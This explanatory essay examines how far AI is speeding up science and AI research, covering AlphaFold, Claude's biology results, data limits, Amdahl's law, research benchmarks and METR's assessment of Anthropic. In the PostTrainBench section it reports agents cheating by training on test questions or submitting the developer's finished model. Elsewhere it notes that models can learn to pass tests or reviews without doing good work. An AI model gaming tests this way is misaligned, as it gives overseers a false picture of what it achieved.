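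Other claims are less settled. Patel counts OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as a solved Millennium Prize problem, and says the AI took 88 hours. Hindustan Times describes the problem as a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. In November, the newspaper still listed only one of the seven prize problems as solved, the Poincaré conjecture, which a person proved. OpenAI also released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. Many came with Lean proofs, but the company warned that the results without them could contain errors.

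By Anthropic's own count, AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But the tests used to check code are weaker than a proof, because they cover only the cases somebody thought to test, and a model can learn to pass them without writing good software. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic grader in SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

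### Proteins and the need for measurements

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, is one of AI's greatest scientific successes, but it depended on decades of laboratory work. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. By 2020 its predictions for many proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971. Measuring a single structure could take months or years.

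AlphaFold also learned from its own output. DeepMind's researchers had an early version predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, kept the predictions in which it was most confident, and trained a new version on these together with the measured structures. So self-generated data can help even when there is no easy way to check it. But the network's confidence was a useful filter only because it had already learned from real measurements.

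AI systems can also find new patterns in existing measurements. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a huge DNA database for unusual enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA next to the gene for such an enzyme. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

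Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used his work. Mestre said coincidences happen, and nobody could be sure without looking more closely at what the agents had done.

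Even if Claude found the pattern independently, it relied on other people's measurements. Researchers had collected the DNA from places such as the ocean and soil, and the agents supported their hypothesis with data from a 2022 experiment on infected microbes. The search also produced only a candidate system. Nobody has established what it does or shown that it can edit genes, and searching the same databases further is unlikely to settle either question.

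### How much laboratory work AI can save

In November 2026, Anthropic published a preprint on vaults, hollow protein structures whose purpose is unknown. Biologists had confirmed them only in more complex organisms, such as animals. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Claude searched 15 billion proteins and found possible relatives of the main vault protein in 29 large groups of bacteria. Claude then helped choose 44 genes for laboratory tests, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). Fifteen of them yielded protein that the researchers could purify, and 7 of those proteins formed vault-like structures. The other 29 genes may have failed for reasons unrelated to vaults, but the researchers still needed the experiment to find out which of the 15 purified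 proteins would form the structures.

Claude also shortened some of the laboratory work. Anthropic says Claude helped cut the time to purify vaults from three days to 90 minutes, and that it built a structural model in 34 hours instead of several weeks. These savings weaken Kelly's argument that experiments take a fixed time, because part of that time comes from human routine. Still, some of Claude's ideas led to useless experiments. Yuzhen Ye, a bioinformatician at Indiana University, thought the project had relied at least as much on conventional biology as on AI.

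Better predictions can also reduce the number of experiments. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. A researcher would therefore need to test about three to five designs for each success instead of seven to ten, though the tests still take weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that two outside laboratories tested the designs, but that the findings have had no outside peer review.

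The saving may be smaller for more complicated designs. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, points out that as such genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and test rises far faster than the cost of modelling.

Some of the delay in biology comes from retrieving data rather than running experiments. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues gave AI agents 120 requests for records from a public database of viruses. One request should have returned 266 Ebola sequences, but in three attempts an older Claude model returned 106, 15 and 5. In one case, the resulting family tree dated the origin of a 2014 outbreak to 1922. Average accuracy ranged from 17% to 91% across the systems they tested. When the team added a program that retrieved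 the records consistently, every system scored above 90%. Better software can remove this kind of obstacle, though Luebbert notes that biology has few simple checks that are both automatic and meaningful.

### Robots and simulation

Developers could train language models on trillions of words that were already online. There was no comparable record of the movements robots need to learn, so robotics companies have to create one. Physical Intelligence trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In November 2025, another company, Generalist, said it had trained its model GEN-0 on 270,000 hours and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

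Simulation can replace much of the physical practice needed for some skills. In 2020, researchers led by a group at ETH Zurich trained the walking controller of a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, and the robot crossed mud, snow and rubble without further training. Skilled use of the hands has been harder to learn this way. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. It varied the simulated friction, weights and sizes so that the hand would cope with a real cube. The hand solved moderately scrambled cubes 60% of the time and the most difficult ones 20% of the time.

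A simulator contains only the physics that its programmers know and have the computing power to model. Walking depends mainly on the robot's own body and a few points of contact with the ground. A simulator for folding laundry must also model soft materials that keep changing shape. Companies can improve a simulator by comparing it with reality, but that requires real robots.

### The shortage of text

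Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text, probably before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The new date was later partly because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages better and to train on the same text several times.

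Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs. But progress continued in 2025 because developers found other methods, especially reinforcement learning.

These methods ease the shortage of data but require more compute, because the model has to generate every attempt. Transformer cites some guesses that data generation uses around 20% of AI companies' compute. If a company has a fixed stock of chips, producing more training data leaves less compute for experiments.

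### Finding a better way to learn

In the July 2026 article in Transformer, Davidson argued that automated researchers would overcome the shortage by finding a far more data-efficient way to learn. They would have to develop it largely on synthetic data. Sceptics see a catch-22, because today's models do not understand messy real-world settings well enough to create realistic practice tasks set in them. Reed also thinks automated researchers would be worst at finding entirely new learning methods.

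In his own essay, Reed goes further and argues that the data needed for most tasks does not exist. The internet contains much writing about how to run a company, but almost no step-by-step records of anyone doing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code itself is the work. Some information cannot exist in advance. For example, nobody knows whether customers will want a product until they can buy it.

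Forethought replies that a software-driven explosion would not depend on a growing supply of data. Software progress by definition includes getting the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. Forethought acknowledges two other problems. First, developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts, who will have less to offer once AI surpasses them. AI would then have to create better examples from scratch, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual.

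The second problem is that when automated researchers invent a replacement for the transformer, AI systems will have little writing about it to learn from. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it, and a handful of AI-written papers on the replacement will not make up for the difference. AI systems could then become worse at AI research just after a breakthrough, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax".

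Forethought expects both problems to slow each round of improvement by about the same proportion. Suppose three rounds would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they last 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

This conclusion requires the penalty to stay roughly constant. By the author's calculation, if it grew by a third with each round, all three rounds in the example would last 18 months and progress would not accelerate. The penalty might grow this way if each new method were less like anything people had written about. Forethought expects the penalty to shrink, because better learning methods would eventually let AI master new ideas without many examples. But it concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the full automation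 of AI research, which has to come first.

### Whether skill carries over

For the wider economy, the dispute depends on whether progress in fields where results can be checked quickly leads to progress in fields where checking is slow. Forethought argues that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do, though it accepts that a network trained only on chess cannot play Go. Besides the transformer, its examples are AlphaZero, which used the same method to learn three different games, and the human brain, which evolved in hunter-gatherers but can learn string theory.

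AlphaZero's method worked for several games, but it learned each one from scratch, and the exact rules let it practise and check its results easily. A method developed on mathematics and programming would still need laboratory results to learn which drugs work. The human brain is a better example of learning from little data, but it evolved in the physical world, so it does not show that researchers could develop a method that learns from so little data entirely on computers.

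Recent training provides some evidence that skills do not transfer broadly. Reed points out that developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning for well over a year without showing that its gains spread far beyond the tasks they train on. According to Mechanize, an engineer typically spends a week building a training environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. If skills transferred easily, companies would have less reason to pay for so many separate environments. Anthropic's results in biology do not settle whether skills transfer broadly, because the team behind them also trains Claude in biology.

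Forethought suggests that automated researchers could develop a learning method on mathematics and programming, then test how well it transfers by measuring how quickly an AI uses it to learn an unfamiliar video game or specialised accounting software. Once a method had passed such tests, 1,000 people in each occupation could record their work for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience per occupation. Forethought guesses that AI could then learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year. Reed doubts that researchers could recognise the best method without trying methods on a wide range of real problems.

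There is little sign so far that training has become much more data-efficient. Reed cites analyses that attribute most past gains in training efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms. In *the sample efficiency black hole* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel argued that data is the main driver of progress. Free models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months, which he attributed to rivals being able to copy data from a model's answers but not its training tricks. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency. It is more hopeful about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its instructions. This already takes far less data than training.

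## How much of AI research AI systems can now do

AI systems have become very good at the parts of AI research that give quick, clear feedback. The parts they still do badly matter at least as much for a software-driven intelligence explosion, because a small share of the work can limit how fast all of the research moves.

### Why the last tasks matter

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 90 spent on code and experiments and 10 on deciding what to try. If AI does the first part instantly, the project still takes 10 hours, so it can go at most ten times as fast. If the deciding takes only 2 of the 100 hours, the limit is fifty times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

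speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

Here *h* is the share of the original work that stays at its old speed, and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes. The table shows the speed-up of the whole project.

| Share of work at the old speed | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 100 times as fast | Rest is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |

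The last tasks left to automate matter more as AI gets faster at everything else. Cutting the share of work still done at the old speed from 10% to 2% makes the project about 1.6 times as fast if AI does the rest at ten times the old speed, but five times as fast if AI does the rest instantly.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. Anthropic's engineers already produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck. The company has added an automated reviewer, and a test on past changes suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website.

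Amdahl's limit assumes that each project keeps needing the same slow work, but a company may be able to reorganise projects to need less of it. A researcher who now spends ten hours choosing the best idea could spend one hour listing ten plausible ones and have AI test them all. If the results were as good, the project would take one hour and the speed-up would be 100-fold. This replaces judgement with experiments, so it needs more compute and works only if the experiments clearly show which idea is best. Davidson's 2023 estimates allow for some of this, since only the lowest matches Amdahl's limit.

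### Tasks that a program can score

In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that compares AI agents with human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents made faster early progress but gained less from extra time.

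METR later included these problems in the larger set it uses to measure the length of the longest tasks AI can complete. According to Anthropic, that length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, which is close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. Humans have therefore probably lost their advantage at eight hours on many tasks of this kind.

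Other benchmarks test whole stages of AI development. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small language model that had only been pre-trained, and ten hours on one advanced chip to raise the model's score on a given test. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 began training on about 200,000 examples and lost almost six hours when the job timed out. The agent then switched to a much smaller dataset and still raised the model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37%.

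Across four small models and seven tests, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions released by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained models' score to 18.1%, so most of the agent's gain was possible without any training. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting the developer's finished model. When an AI judge caught them, they received only the untrained model's score.

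Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for three of the four models. On one of them, Qwen3-4B, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol raised the untrained model's average from 4.5% to 36.5%. The developer's version averaged 44.8%, so by the author's calculation the agent closed about 79% of the gap. The best agent in March had closed 36% across all four models, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Qwen3-4B may be easier to improve than the others.

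| Test | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Using software functions | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School arithmetic | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 49.2% |

The agents have an advantage in this comparison because they train a separate model for each test, while the developer's version has to be good at everything. However, developers can use thousands of hours of chip time, and the agents get only ten.

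Anthropic gives each new Claude model a narrower task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these gains depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs would speed up far less. Comparing models with people on the same code is more informative than the size of the gains.

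Scored problems can also leave room for new ideas. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed all the experiments themselves. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

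### Questions without a score

Much of AI research has no score to improve. In that work, someone has to decide what evidence would answer a question and recognise when an approach has failed.

One way to test AI on research is to submit its papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed review at a workshop. But this kind of review is unreliable. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes.

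In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

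One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data starts receiving a different kind of data. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to run the model, and separate credit for experiments.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, but people had to fix only one technical fault. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents reported negative results honestly.

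Even so, the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and writing so dense that it hid what the agent had done.

The agents struggled most with deciding what to do when their first ideas failed. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, rejected them all, and spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that inference "a huge leap".

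More time or money would probably not have helped much, because both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It made most of the same mistakes. Claude Fable 5 also made most of them when the researchers asked it to improve the original agent's software. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems.

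Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders had also publicly doubted that recursive self-improvement would soon lead to superintelligence, which they disclose as a potential bias. This bias is unlikely to explain such low scores by itself, since most of the AI reviewers disliked the papers too. But the test used a demanding standard, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much progress at leading AI companies depends on this kind of research rather than on steadily improving a known score.

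### What the companies report

The companies know best what their researchers do, but they also choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, based on the lines added to its main codebase that it could attribute to Claude. Its leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. By either figure, people now write little of the code themselves, but the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much of the research it does, because a researcher may need only a few words to tell Claude which experiment to build.

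Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results. Anthropic uses "open-ended" differently from the study by Kirgis and colleagues. In Anthropic's example, an engineer asked Claude to find out why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude had to work out its own method, but there was a definite fault to find, and Claude could confirm that its solution worked.

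Anthropic's newer index tries to cover research and development as a whole. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated AI's role in the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI that finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use without people. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

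Of the work that Anthropic measured, Claude led less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI at least collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of it, but The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

The rise in the index is too large to dismiss, but its level is hard to interpret. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders cannot check the internal records. The remaining 74% may also contain the hardest work. If so, the index could keep rising quickly and then stall.

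OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a member of its research organisation worked, though this figure doesn't measure what the agents achieved.

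OpenAI's report also shows that the agents still need direction. An AI classifier sorted tasks by how long they would take a person and judged whether the agents had succeeded, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

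OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The intern, OpenAI's first goal, does not need to choose its own questions, so reaching that goal is weak evidence that the automated researcher is close.

### Whether research judgement can be trained

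The controlled tests and the companies' reports broadly indicate that AI can do most of the engineering and is often better than people when the goal is clear, but that people still choose the goals and decide when to change course. Researchers disagree about whether AI will soon learn to make those decisions too.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. The company looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's answer as better in 51% of cases for the best model available in November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview.

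Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these numbers do not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more meaningful, but it measures only single steps, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed over several days.

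AI reviewers might help train agents to have better judgement. If the reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could reward agents for work that passes review, as they already reward correct answers in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but both papers in their study were bad, so they cannot tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. An agent might also learn to pass review without doing better research.

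Developers have begun to train agents for parts of AI research. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates large numbers of post-training tasks, so that a model can learn from records of agents attempting them. This training should help with tasks like those in PostTrainBench. It is less clear whether it would teach an agent to question its own approach, because a post-training task comes with a fixed goal and a score.

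Current models also seem to be poor at learning from their own failures. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which leading models did not improve at a complex board game even after 30 tries, though they could write notes to themselves between attempts. A researcher who learned so little from failed experiments would struggle to develop judgement, however many experiments they could run. Anthropic says that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce good judgement, and that a new kind of network might be necessary.

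The evidence so far suggests that judgement can be trained, at least in part. Models have quickly improved at most research skills that developers can measure, and have made some progress at choosing the next step. But judgement about a whole project takes longer to test, and developers have few examples of it to train on. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations that months-long AI research projects will be automated in mid-2028, though open-ended projects could take longer to automate.

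Anthropic argues that AI could greatly accelerate research even without good judgement, because major new ideas such as the transformer are years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI substantially accelerates research before fully automating it.

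Anthropic describes setting the direction as a single-digit percentage of the work of research. Amdahl's law implies that research could go more than ten times as fast if AI did everything else instantly. Speeding it up further would require AI to take over some of the judgement involved in setting the direction, or people to find ways of working that need less of it.

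## How much AI has already sped up AI progress

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying the company's research, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These estimates are compatible because people can get through their own work much faster without the company producing better models at the same rate. Neither estimate shows that progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips, which a software-driven explosion would require.

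### Why 12 times can become 2

The higher figure is weak evidence even about individual workers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff gave their estimates by voting with emoji reactions in Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the average was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

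Even with an accurate answer, we would know little about the company's pace. By the author's calculation, if AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and the other 45% took as long as before, the whole process would be only about twice as fast. That 45% might include waiting for training runs.

Some of the extra work is also worth less than the work people did before. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that AI now lets staff test many ideas they would once have skipped because each test took a day or two to set up. Since people didn't think these extra experiments were worth that effort, someone who runs 12 experiments instead of one probably doesn't learn 12 times as much.

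Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for claims that AI multiplies productivity. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic benefits as much from its AI as it would from having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI. This work includes meetings, thinking and writing as well as programming. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

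Measuring productivity by counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic called the eightfold rise in its engineers' code output "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity gain.

### METR's measurement

METR had to estimate Anthropic's pace of progress by looking at its models rather than its staff. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

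METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the length of tasks AI can complete roughly doubles with every five-point rise on its own index, so a steady rise in points means exponential growth in task length. By this rule, if a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, task length used to grow 4-fold a year and now grows about 14-fold.

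METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier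 models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Three recent models that Anthropic has not released made a lasting acceleration more plausible. The public models alone could also reflect one large jump with Mythos, followed by a return to Anthropic's old pace. Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. METR placed models on the timeline by when most Anthropic employees could use them.

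After weighing the index with its other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. It had started out expecting no substantial acceleration, because returns to research tend to diminish and so much progress depends on growing compute. Doubling the pace would therefore take a remarkable increase in something other than compute.

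### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that the extra speed did not come from faster growth in training compute, which strengthens the evidence that software progress accelerated. The author calculates that if half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing training compute, and that contribution stayed the same, software progress would have had to become 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

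To rule out training compute as an explanation for faster progress, METR only needed to find that it had kept growing at about its usual rate. The finding therefore does not show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. It also concerns only training, so by itself it does not rule out that Anthropic devoted more chips to experiments or to running AI agents.

METR's subjective guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since then.

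AI made most of that contribution by helping people. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though they saw "signs of life". So a company can apparently speed up its research considerably before fully automating it. METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

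### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other companies go faster.

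In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes an even stronger case. That may be true, but METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free in this work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. These precautions make deliberate bias less likely, but they cannot replace evidence that other researchers can examine.

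The index favours tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to grade. Automated researchers also do best on such tasks, so the same skill could raise the scores and speed up the research without judgement improving as much. METR did not claim to know how far the acceleration extends to less clearly defined work.

The earlier period used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20% faster than its pace in those years, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But the estimate could instead be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and noted that the index had sometimes understated how quickly AI's real-world effects were growing.

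### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had been publishing estimates of its own for months. They describe several different quantities, which makes them hard to compare.

| When | Where | What it describes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | essay on AI building itself | code per engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times as much |
| August 2026 | public risk report | pace of research, compared with having no AI | faster, but less than 2 times |
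| August 2026 | private version of that report | the same | just under 2, and possibly more |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | speed-up | at least 1.5 times |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | acceleration of progress | 1.7 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Haiku's system card (the technical document a company publishes with a new model) because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

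Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had become less confident that AI was speeding up its research by a factor below two. Its most concrete tests were becoming less useful because the models did too well on them. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's risk report gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also said the company might plausibly be above two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

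METR's later figure does not by itself prove the August statement wrong, because the two use different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the pace before October 2025. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without that added help would be about 1.2, so the added help would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, by the author's calculation. The full effect of AI would be somewhat larger, because Anthropic's researchers were already using it before October 2025.

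METR nevertheless concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

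McCandlish responded on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against the thresholds in its safety policy.

### Whether the acceleration shows up elsewhere

METR studied only one company, so its finding may not hold across the industry. Epoch AI's public index is a natural comparison, but it covers only models that outsiders can use, so it will show the effect of a company's newest systems late if the company keeps them internal for months. The estimate of 1.4 with every developer's models included suggests that the acceleration depends partly on how one scores Anthropic's models against the others.

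The practical meaning of a given number of points is also uncertain. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the rise in the index from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of task length. That would raise the length of task the model completes half the time from 12 hours to 87. METR's tests could show only that the length for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The 87-hour figure could be right, but it depends on a rule of thumb holding beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

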